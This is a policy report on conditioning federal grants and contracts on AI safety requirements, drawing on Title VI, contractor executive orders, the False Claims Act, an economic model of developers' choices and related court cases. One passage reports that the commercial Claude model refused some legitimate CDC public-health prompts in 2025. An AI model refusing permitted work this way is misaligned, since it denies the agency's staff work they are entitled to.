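# Conditioning public money on safety requirements for AI developers

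## How governments attach conditions to public money

A funding condition is a requirement that an organization must meet to receive or keep public money. Governments use these conditions to change how private organizations behave without passing a law that binds everyone. A hospital, university or company that dislikes a condition can turn down the money. In 1966 the United States used this method to desegregate hospitals. To collect payments from Medicare, the new federal insurance program for the elderly, hospitals had to admit and treat patients without regard to race.

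Some researchers and policymakers want to attach safety conditions to public money for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Federal contracts for services that rely on AI totaled more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, according to Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024) in *The Federal Government’s Power of the Purse*, a study for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology. Agencies can also make grants for AI research, lend computing time and lease land for data centers. Who writes a condition, who checks it and what happens when someone breaks it all depend on the form of support.

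### Grants and Title VI

A grant supports someone else's work, such as a state's health program or a university's laboratory. Congress sets the broadest conditions by statute, and the agency that awards the money adds its own regulations and terms. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, maintains a common set of rules for managing grants, the Uniform Guidance. The recipient usually signs an "assurance," a contract in which it promises to comply. If it passes some of the money on to other organizations, it must also monitor them. According to the Justice Department's *Title VI Legal Manual*, a state agency that funds local charities with federal money must generally collect compliance reports from them, and a court can hold the agency liable for failing to act on their violations.

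The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) records that on May 29, 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed to amend the Uniform Guidance, the rules for federal grants. The proposal would let agencies end or suspend an award in the "national interest," with few procedural protections for the recipient, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the stopgap spending law of September 2 blocks OMB from finalizing the changes through December 11, 2026.

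The best-known grant condition in American law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Section 601 bans excluding anyone in the United States, denying them benefits or discriminating against them on the ground of race, color or national origin "under any program or activity receiving Federal financial assistance." The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Title VI... one year after* (1966) counted almost 200 major programs covered by the ban, with more than $18 billion in federal aid due in the fiscal year that ended in June 1966.

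Section 602, which stands in the U.S. Code's *§ 2000d–1*, governs enforcement. Agencies first issue general rules, which need the President's approval (since 1980, the Attorney General's). An agency that then wants to cut off a recipient's money has to go through four steps:

1. It notifies the recipient of the failure and determines that it cannot secure compliance by voluntary means.
2. It offers the recipient a hearing and makes an express finding, on the record, that the recipient did not comply.
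3. The head of the agency sends a full written report, with the grounds for the decision, to the House and Senate committees responsible for the program.
4. The agency waits 30 days after filing the report before the cutoff takes effect.

Lawyers at the Justice Department have advised that only a final administrative decision to end assistance triggers the report, so an agency can negotiate, investigate and hold a hearing without reporting to Congress. The cutoff applies only to the recipient named in the finding, and only to the program, or part of a program, where the violation occurred. A finding against a city's clinics does not by itself end funding for the city's schools. The recipient can then ask a court to review the decision. Instead of cutting off money, an agency can enforce the rules by "any other means authorized by law," such as referring the case to the Justice Department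 for a lawsuit. It must still give notice and try for voluntary compliance first.

All this makes a cutoff slow and public, and agencies have usually relied on signed assurances instead. The Commission on Civil Rights checked how well these assurances worked in the second half of 1965, when its staff visited 39 hospitals, nearly all in the South. All but two had filed an assurance. Eleven had made significant changes in how they assigned patients and staff or opened their public facilities. Others had made partial changes, and some were still segregating. In Richmond, Virginia, the 177-bed St. Philip Hospital still took only Black patients that July. A promise that an agency accepts without inspection is usually called self-attestation, and it is as tempting a shortcut with AI companies as it was with hospitals because it takes the agency almost no effort.

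### Land, equipment and computing

Under the regulations that the Justice Department describes, federal assistance includes cash as well as land, equipment, training and the loan of federal staff, provided that the recipient pays nothing or less than the market price for them. Assistance in the form of property can last a long time. In one example from the department's manual, a state built a prison on land that the Defense Department had donated sixteen years earlier. The state still counts as a recipient because the prison still stands on that land, and the obligations would pass to a successor that used the land for a similar purpose.

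Government-provided computing also appears to count as assistance. In a 1986 case, *Kamen v. American Telephone & Telegraph*, a federal appeals court found it plausible that AT&T had received assistance by using government satellite-launching facilities and technology. Free time on a government supercomputer looks similar, but time rented at the full market rate does not. Nor do most tax breaks, licenses or loan guarantees, even when they are valuable to the company.

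An agency that leases out a site at full market rent can still set conditions, but it does so as a landlord. It writes its terms into the lease, inspects the site or asks for reports, and ends the lease if the tenant breaks the terms.

### Purchases and the orders on contractors

Title VI does not cover procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. While Congress was debating the bill, Attorney General Robert Kennedy told a senator that "Title VI does not apply to procurement contracts." Courts have agreed. One held that Boeing's contract to supply a fighter aircraft was not assistance. Another reasoned that "assistance" implies a subsidy or a transfer at a reduced price, so a purchase at fair market value does not qualify.

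Presidents set the rules for contractors separately, by executive order. In September 1965 Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. An office in the Labor Department enforced it. The order's effect on hiring is one of the better-studied questions about funding conditions. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, after almost sixty years, and let contractors keep following the old rules for 90 days (*Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity*, Federal Register, 2025). He could do this alone, whereas repealing Title VI, a statute, would take an act of Congress.

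The Medicare hospital precedent therefore comes from the law of assistance, while an agency that pays the market price for an AI model is making a purchase. Applying the precedent to AI contracts means adapting it to procurement law.

A President can use an executive order to add a condition to federal contracts. Executive Order 14398 of March 26, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), concerns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. It gave agencies 30 days to add a clause to their contracts in which the contractor promises not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting, training and the use of its resources. The contractor must also let the agency inspect its books, records and accounts. It must include the clause in its subcontracts (known as flow-down) and report any violation by a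 subcontractor that it knows of or could reasonably know of. If a contractor breaks the clause, the agency can cancel the contract and declare the company ineligible for future ones (debarment).

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing code, contains standard contract clauses, and changing it normally requires a formal rulemaking. The council that maintains it used a faster route here, a class deviation, which lets agencies depart from the regulation for a whole category of contracts in the meantime. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*, the council told contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts by July 24, 2026. If a company refused, the officers were to consider terminating its contract "for convenience," which means ending it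 without accusing the company of a breach.

A contractor has less protection here than a grant recipient has under section 602, because the clause itself doesn't provide for a hearing, a report to Congress or a 30-day wait. The faster process would be equally useful to a government that wanted to add AI safety terms to its contracts within months and to one that wanted to remove them or demand something else.

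It is less certain how far such a clause reaches into a company. This one opens with the words "in connection with the performance of work under this contract." On October 14, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland declined to block the order, finding that it prohibits only intentional discrimination that is already illegal. The lawyers who lost that motion welcomed part of the ruling, which they read as confining the order to work on the specific contract that contains the clause (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). A second suit, by 19 states and Washington, DC, was still pending. Trump's January 2025 order used broader wording. It makes contractors and grant recipients certify that they do not operate "any programs promoting DEI" that violate antidiscrimination law, whether or not the programs relate to the funded work. In February 2026,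 a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction against that order and its companion (JD Supra, *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders*).

### The False Claims Act

The certification in the 2025 order and the clause in the 2026 order both get much of their force from the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute. Anyone who makes a false claim for federal money, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. A company that sends an invoice after falsely stating that it complied with a contract term can be liable even if the goods arrived on time, but only if the false statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay. Because materiality is a necessary element of the claim, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Executive Order Proposes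 New Contract Clause Regarding DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026) points out, the 2026 clause has contractors acknowledge in advance that compliance is material. This acknowledgment helps the government but does not settle the matter, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a term a condition of payment is not enough to make it material, and that courts should also look at whether the government actually refuses to pay when it learns of violations. Private citizens, often a company's own employees, can bring these suits on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover.

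The Act punishes false statements about a practice, so it does not cover a bad practice that a company describes honestly. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how a condition is worded. The law firm Wiley notes in *New Executive Order Rescinds EO11246 and Directs Changes to Nondiscrimination Landscape* that recent cybersecurity cases concerned specific obligations written into the contract, whereas the 2025 order tries to turn a broad and changing body of law into a contract term. If an AI developer certifies that it ran a named test on every model before release but skipped one, an employee who knows about it may have grounds for a case. A certification that the developer builds AI "responsibly" would be very hard to prove false.

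### What a condition could ask of an AI developer

Suppose a benefits agency buys access to a model from a frontier developer and uses it to summarize claimants' files. The agency could require the developer to store the agency's data on approved servers and not to train on it. This is a product requirement, a term about the system sold. The agency can check much of it on the system it bought, and the developer can comply by building a separate government version without changing the rest of its business.

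The agency could also require a caseworker to review every summary before anyone denies a claim. This is a use requirement, which binds the agency's own staff, and the developer may never know about it.

The contract could instead require the developer to test every model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, including models the agency will never buy. This is a conduct requirement, a contract term about how the developer trains, tests, secures and releases its models in general. The agency cannot verify compliance by examining the model it bought, so it has to rely on the developer's internal records, an outside inspector or the developer's word.

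Some practices can be either product or conduct requirements, depending on their scope. A duty to report incidents is a product requirement if it covers only failures in the agency's own system, and a conduct requirement if it covers every serious failure at the company. A requirement to test only the model the agency is buying is formally a product requirement, but the test also benefits the public when the developer sells them the same model.

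People who want safety conditions want different kinds. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues asked agencies to evaluate vendors before awarding a contract and monitor them afterwards, build independent audits into the purchase, publish assessments of a system's likely impact, and keep humans able to intervene. Nearly all of these measures concern the purchased system or how the agency handles it. Those who worry most about frontier models tend to ask for conduct requirements: tests for dangerous abilities before release, protection of the trained model against theft, and prompt reports when something goes wrong.

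CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, came closer to that second list in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, which examined how purchasing rules could make suppliers follow good practice in developing AI. CSET used cybersecurity as its model, where the government's buying power helped make its own framework a "de facto standard" for industries and governments worldwide. Both studies date from the Biden administration and build on AI purchasing guidance that has since been replaced, but the practical difficulties CSET identified from cybersecurity remain. Compliance audits are expensive, and the government lacks the staff and skills to do them all itself. CSET proposed sorting AI systems by risk, reserving audits for the riskier ones and letting outside auditors do much of the work, with the government giving final approval.

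## When a developer has reason to accept a safety condition

When the government offers a frontier developer money with safety conditions, the developer can take the money and comply, take it and cheat, or decline it. The standard economic approach to cheating comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. A funding condition adds the option of declining the money.

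### A model of the choice

Five quantities describe the decision:

- V is the public money at stake.
- S is the related business that depends on it, such as sales to other government contractors.
- C is the cost of compliance.
- p is the probability that the government catches a developer that cheats.
- F is the penalty for cheating, on top of the lost business.

A developer that walks away gets nothing. One that complies gets V + S − C. One that cheats saves C and keeps V + S with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it loses that business and pays F. On average it gets (1 − p)(V + S) − pF. Complying therefore beats walking away when

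V + S > C

and, comparing the other two payoffs, complying is at least as good as cheating when

C ≤ p(V + S + F).

A developer might have $200 million of government and related business at stake, with compliance costing $30 million and a $100 million penalty for cheating. If it complies, it keeps $170 million. If it is caught cheating, it loses the $200 million and pays the penalty, a total loss of $300 million. Cheating is therefore also worth $170 million on average when p, the probability of being caught, is 0.1. It is worth $185 million if inspectors catch one cheater in twenty, but only $140 million if they catch one in five, which makes complying the better choice.

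Now suppose compliance costs $250 million. A developer that intends to comply would lose $50 million, so it declines. A less scrupulous developer may still sign, because cheating is better than declining until p reaches two-thirds, where 200(1 − p) equals 100p. A condition that costs more than the business is worth can therefore deter honest companies and leave the government buying from those that plan to cheat.

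A heavier penalty can make up for weak inspection, up to a point. With p at 0.02, F has to reach $1.3 billion before the $30 million condition holds. Triple damages under the False Claims Act on a $200 million contract would come to $600 million only if a court counted the full contract value as the government's loss. Self-attestation lowers p further, as it did with the Southern hospitals that signed assurances and kept segregating. According to Hickok (2026), the White House's December 2025 purchasing memo on "unbiased" AI has this weakness because it lets vendors evaluate themselves.

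V and S should measure profit, because a developer that loses a contract also saves the cost of serving it. AI companies rarely publish profit by customer, so we have to use revenue instead, which overstates the government's leverage.

### How much federal money is at stake

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The full $200 million is about 1.2% of that. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, or about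 0.15%. Actual payments can be much lower than the maximum.

A broader measure includes civilian agencies and sales through contractors. In March 2026 Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. That would be more than 5% of the company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which Quartz puts at roughly $9 billion. At the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, the same half billion is less than 1%. Government sales may have exceeded the forecast, but they would have had to reach more than seven times the forecast to keep the same share of revenue.

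Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues put the federal government's total AI contracts at just over $2 billion for fiscal year 2022. That figure is badly out of date, because total AI spending had grown nearly 2.5 times since 2017 and the fiscal year ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, it gives a sense of scale when compared with the revenue of Anthropic, which now takes in $2 billion about every eleven days.

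Hospitals in the 1960s had far more to lose. According to federal health accounts, Medicare paid for roughly a fifth of American hospital care in 1970, four years after it began. Some of that money replaced fees that elderly patients or their insurers had paid, but a hospital that stayed out of the program risked losing the patients as well. The government would have to spend about $3.4 billion a quarter on Claude to put a fifth of Anthropic's current revenue at stake.

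### What a $1 contract does to leverage

In 2025 the cash value of some federal AI deals was close to zero. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, runs a program called OneGov that seeks a single price for the whole government. That August, Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 a year each. Anthropic matched the price later that month, according to MeriTalk. Google then offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and GSA (2025) announced xAI's Grok at $0.42. GSA's *Buy SI*, a page for agency buyers, lists the current prices ("SI" is short for "super intelligence").

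| Product | 2025 offer, per agency | Price as of November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

A developer that sells to an agency for a dollar gives up almost no revenue by refusing a condition. The False Claims Act also deters much less, since three times a one-dollar loss is three dollars, plus a penalty for each false claim. The developer mainly risks losing future sales, because government employees get used to one product and their agency may later pay full price to keep it. V in these deals therefore depends mostly on those possible sales, which are hard for either side to value.

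The bet has started to pay off, as OpenAI's new agreement charges for the amount of text its models process. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and that the deal widens eligibility to about 23 million people by including state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month. For a million users, that fee would total $180 million a year, so the discount is now about as large as a Pentagon contract.

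Anthropic followed in October, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*, reports an estimated $1 billion in savings for the government. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion over the roughly 27 months of the deal. That is around $170 million a quarter, or 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue. This rough inference from a promotional figure suggests that V is no longer trivial in absolute terms, though it is still a small part of the business.

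Pricing by use also makes V easier to withdraw, because an agency with no minimum commitment can cut its spending the day it learns of a violation, without terminating a contract. But without that commitment, the developer has no guaranteed income to offset the cost of compliance.

### Contractors, suppliers and private customers

A developer can have more to lose in business through other government contractors than in its own government contract. Defense contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and the Pentagon has used Anthropic's models through partner companies' platforms. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

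Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least ten times the contract ceiling. Republic World lists examples given by the company's commercial chief, Paul Smith. One partner switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which wiped out more than $100 million in expected revenue. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that the announcement, taken literally, would also have required a supplier of vital chips to stop selling to Anthropic.

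These numbers come from executives who were asking a judge for an injunction, so they are near the worst case. Outside court, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter affected only customers' use of Claude directly within Pentagon contracts, and that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion during the standoff, according to Quartz. But an injunction suspended the measures in late March, before most of the predicted losses could occur, so that growth doesn't prove Rao wrong.

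Most of S in this episode came from an attempt to exclude Anthropic from other companies' business as well as the government's. A developer that declines a contract with a safety clause would normally keep its sales to defense contractors and banks. A safety condition would affect those sales if it came with a flow-down, such as a rule that contractors may use only models from developers that meet the testing standard. That rule would also raise compliance costs for companies that have no say in how a model is trained, and the government would need separate legal authority to impose it.

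S might also include private customers whom a government contract helps to win. Anthropic went through an 18-month review for its Top Secret facility clearance, which might reassure a bank choosing an AI supplier. But the dispute showed only how customers react when a company loses the government's approval, and their reactions were mixed. Some financial firms pulled back, while paid consumer subscriptions to Claude more than doubled. The financial firms may have feared the Pentagon more than they doubted the product, so their reaction is weak evidence that a safety certificate would bring in sales. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute may still lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to ask for extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

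### What compliance costs

C is the hardest quantity for an outsider to estimate, because the companies that know it have reason to exaggerate it. Their objections hint at which terms they find expensive. After GSA revised its draft clause for AI contracts in 2026, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These terms are very different from a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities, so we can't infer from the complaints what such a test would cost.

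A model that includes only money doesn't explain the Pentagon dispute well. The two limits that Anthropic wouldn't give up, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, were terms in a usage policy. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its AI models. Deleting them would have required no engineering. With C near zero and billions of dollars at risk, the model predicts that Anthropic would agree. The company refused, and told the court that giving way would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

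One can save the model by adding to C whatever a company would suffer from acting against its stated principles, such as angry employees or lost trust. Anthropic's legal form also matters, because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic says it had previously given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But an agency can't calculate C in advance if it includes such things, and the model becomes much more useful for explaining a refusal than for predicting one.

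A developer's convictions can also lower C. If it already tests its models before release and guards them against theft, a contract requiring the same adds little cost beyond paperwork. The developer will sign readily, and its behavior will hardly change. The condition mainly changes the behavior of developers that wouldn't have adopted the practice on their own but find it cheaper than losing the business. Agencies therefore learn little from a high acceptance rate unless they also know what the companies were doing before.

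### Separate government versions

A developer can shrink C by changing only the product it sells to the government. Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon since March 2025 with "Claude Gov," a set of models for national security users. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

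A separate version of the model for government use made sense for both sides. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A public health laboratory may need answers about pathogens that a company would rather not give to everyone. But a separate version also means that the government's requirements for its own model, whether strict or lax, need not apply to the models other customers use.

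If the developer with $200 million at stake would have to spend $250 million to change its practices across the company, but only $20 million to make a compliant government version, it will reject a condition that requires the first and accept one that requires the second. An official who wants to report success will be tempted to write the second condition, which is a product requirement. That works for an agency worried about leaks of its own data, but it doesn't address the risk that someone will steal the developer's most capable model or use the public version to build a weapon.

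### When the government needs the product

In the model so far, a developer that refuses loses the business. But the government would often rather keep the product. Let q be the probability that the government takes its money elsewhere. Refusing then costs the developer q(V + S) on average, and it has reason to comply only if this exceeds C. With $200 million at stake and a compliance cost of $30 million, q must be above 0.15. If compliance costs $150 million, q must be above 0.75, and a developer that doubts the threat will refuse.

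Developers have had good reason to doubt that the government will stop buying from them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, then moved to disable it in February, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In October, HHS announced that it would extend its Claude service without an open competition, saying that no other product could meet its needs. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who read the notice as an apparent admission of dependence. The Pentagon's position was also less firm than its language. In March, a day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here." By April, White House officials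 were discussing work with the company on its new model, Mythos.

Tillipman thought HHS probably had alternatives. The notice asked for fairly general services such as chat, drafting and summarization, which several companies sell. If she is right, HHS depends on its supplier because switching is difficult, and agencies can reduce such dependence by keeping more than one supplier ready. HHS says it plans a competition with several winners. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from," and for common office tasks this was a credible threat.

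However, competition among developers can help or hurt safety. An agency with four suppliers can drop one that won't test its models, but it can just as easily drop one that insists on limits its rivals don't have. When only one company has the most capable model, as may happen with tools for finding software vulnerabilities, the agency that most wants that model is least able to set terms.

### How federal buying changed the computer market

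Federal purchasing can still change products for everyone, and advocates of AI conditions hope to repeat that effect with AI. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the government's purchases partly shape the market, and that new purchasing practices may lead the largest companies to improve their own practices.

Energy-efficient computers are a good example. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency introduced Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that switch to a low-power mode when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845, which gave agencies 180 days to start buying computers, monitors and printers that met the standard, with exceptions for cost, availability and performance. The federal government was then the world's largest computer buyer. By the end of the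 decade most new computers and nearly all new monitors qualified for the label.

The order was only partly responsible, because major manufacturers had joined the program before Clinton signed it and could borrow power-saving technology from laptops. These facts also explain why the condition was so easy to accept, since they meant that C was small. Anyone with a power meter could check a machine, so p was high. Customers saved on electricity, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell the same machines to everyone, and keeping a second, less efficient product line for private buyers would have been a nuisance.

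AI developers can separate their customers more easily, because adjusting a trained model to answer government users differently costs far less than training it. But training a second frontier model for one buyer would be very expensive. If the government and commercial versions start from the same underlying model, a requirement to test that model or protect it from theft necessarily benefits both.

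## Which conditions American law allows

No American court appears to have ruled on a funding condition that requires an AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, so we have to predict how one would fare from cases about drinking ages, vaccines, strikes and campus speech. Courts decided those cases mostly on who wrote the condition and how far it reached beyond what the government was paying for.

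Three conditions an agency might set for a developer illustrate the difference: testing the model the agency buys, testing every model the developer releases, and publishing the developer's safety policy.

### Grants to states

In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress must state unambiguously any conditions it attaches to grants to states. It described spending legislation as "much in the nature of a contract," which a state cannot knowingly accept if the conditions are unclear. The case concerned a 1975 law that gave states money to care for people with developmental disabilities. The law's "bill of rights" declared that these people have a right to appropriate treatment in the setting that least restricts their liberty. A lower court had ruled that this declaration obliged states to provide such treatment at their own expense, but the Supreme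 Court disagreed. Nearby sections of the law used the words "as a condition," but the bill of rights did not. Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million under the law in 1976, and the Court would not assume that Congress had silently attached "massive financial obligations" to such grants.

The requirement of clear notice also protects private recipients. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf patient sued a physical therapy business that had refused to provide a sign language interpreter. By taking Medicare and Medicaid money, the business had agreed not to discriminate. But the Supreme Court held that the patient could not recover damages for emotional distress, because a business accepting the money would not have known it was agreeing to pay such damages. A developer with a research grant could make a similar argument about a vague duty to build AI safely.

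A condition must also relate to the program it is attached to. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a law that withheld 5% of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the law because young people were driving across state lines to drink and Congress was paying for safe highways. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that Congress could require the highways it funded to be safe but could not use the money to change state rules only loosely connected to road safety. Her distinction, which the majority did not adopt, resembles the one between testing the model the government buys and testing all the others.

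South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the average state stood to lose more than 10%. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a state that declined the expansion could also lose its existing Medicaid money. Seven of the nine justices found the threat coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head." The Court let states refuse the expansion and keep their old funding. It did not say how large a loss, between half a percent and 10% of a state's budget, becomes coercive, which leaves room for argument when federal officials tie states' broadband money to their AI laws.

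A developer would have trouble relying on *NFIB*, because the ruling protects states as governments with their own constitutional standing. A company like Anthropic, with federal sales at around 1% of its revenue, could also hardly claim that losing the contract alone left it no choice but to accept the condition. A private company's better constitutional objection is usually that a condition interferes with its speech.

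### Conditions on speech

In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a group of law schools challenged a federal funding condition that required universities to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. The schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people. If one law school refused access, the whole university could lose certain federal funds, so the condition reached beyond any particular grant. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. The Court reasoned that giving recruiters access was conduct rather than speech, and that the schools could still criticize the military. It also reasoned that Congress could have required access directly, so it could make access a condition of funding.

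Seven years later, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups worked with sex workers to prevent infections and feared that such a policy would make this harder. No one challenged a separate ban on using the money to promote prostitution.

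The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government funds from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded program. An organization cannot profess a belief while spending a federal grant and then deny it while spending private donations. The policy requirement therefore affected everything the groups said, including in work the government had not paid for.

Roberts acknowledged in his opinion that the line is hard to draw, since the government can always try to define its program broadly enough to include the condition. For example, an agency could define its program as buying AI from companies that share its view of the risks. If courts accepted that definition, the limit would rule out very few conditions.

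### The Harvard case

A federal judge applied these ideas to a much larger sum in 2025. On April 11, the Trump administration sent Harvard University a letter with ten terms for keeping its federal funding. Only one concerned antisemitism, the administration's stated reason for acting, while six concerned matters such as who could lead the university, teach there or be admitted. Harvard refused on April 14. Within hours, officials froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts.

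Judge Allison Burroughs' *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025), issued that September, held that the government had retaliated against Harvard for protected speech. It also held that the government's terms were unconstitutional because they were meant to bring the university's hiring, admissions and teaching into line with the government's views. Burroughs counted Harvard's refusal as speech because the university had explicitly refused in order to defend its First Amendment rights. The administration had argued that its letter was an opening offer and that turning down an offer isn't speech. A developer that publicly rejects a condition on similar grounds could use Burroughs' reasoning.

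But a developer that sells to the government is a contractor, and courts weigh a contractor's free speech against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The administration asked Judge Burroughs to apply that test to Harvard. She declined, partly because academic freedom was at stake, but added that Harvard would have won even under that test. The test matters more for a company such as Anthropic, which also accused the government of retaliation after its dispute with the Pentagon.

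Burroughs' other main holding was that the agencies had to follow Title VI's procedure for cutting off money. Nobody disputed that they had skipped every step, from the first notice to the report to Congress. The government relied instead on a regulation that lets agencies end grants that no longer serve "agency priorities." Burroughs pointed out that the regulation applies only "to the extent authorized by law," and that Congress had already prescribed how agencies must deal with discrimination. An agency could not avoid those steps by calling the fight against discrimination a priority.

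Those steps protect only recipients accused of discrimination. A laboratory that broke an AI safety term in its grant could not demand a Title VI hearing, and the agency could try to end the grant under the "agency priorities" regulation.

The October 2025 *Judgment* permanently barred the agencies from enforcing the freezes and terminations. It also barred them from refusing Harvard new grants or contracts in retaliation for its speech, or on grounds of discrimination without following Title VI. The government appealed. Harvard Magazine's *Government Seeks to Move Funding Case to Contracts Court* reports that the government's brief shifted from civil rights to jurisdiction. The government now argues that the terminations are a contract dispute, which only the Court of Federal Claims can hear.

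That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to change its behavior. Burroughs had concluded that the constitutional and Title VI claims belonged in her court, but that the separate claim that the termination letters were arbitrary did not. If the government wins this point, a recipient that loses its funding over an unlawful condition may have to sue for damages while its research stops.

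The First Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on October 5, 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), the government's lawyer argued that the grants allowed the government to end them "for any policy reason," even the university's use of lead paint. The three judges seemed skeptical, and Judge Sandra Lynch said the government had made no findings and conducted no investigation. News coverage through early December shows no decision.

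Other courts have held the government to required steps and limits. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed a government suit over Harvard's admissions data because the government had not taken steps required before suing, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now*. In January 2026 the First Circuit upheld a ruling that stopped the National Institutes of Health from capping every university's overhead payments at 15%, as Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Prohibiting NIH from Capping Reimbursements* (2026) reports. Congress had earlier rejected such a cap, as Shaw points out in *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. An agency that wants to add a safety term to all its grants at once would first have to check what Congress has enacted about those grants.

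The government has done better in court with certifications that mostly repeat existing law, as in this year's rulings on the two DEI orders. An AI clause that only required developers to obey existing law would be similarly easy to defend, but it would change little apart from exposing them to liability under the False Claims Act.

### What a President can demand of contractors

A President who orders every agency to add a term to its contracts usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949, which Congress passed to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. The Act lets the President issue policies he considers necessary to carry it out, and courts disagree about how much power that gives him.

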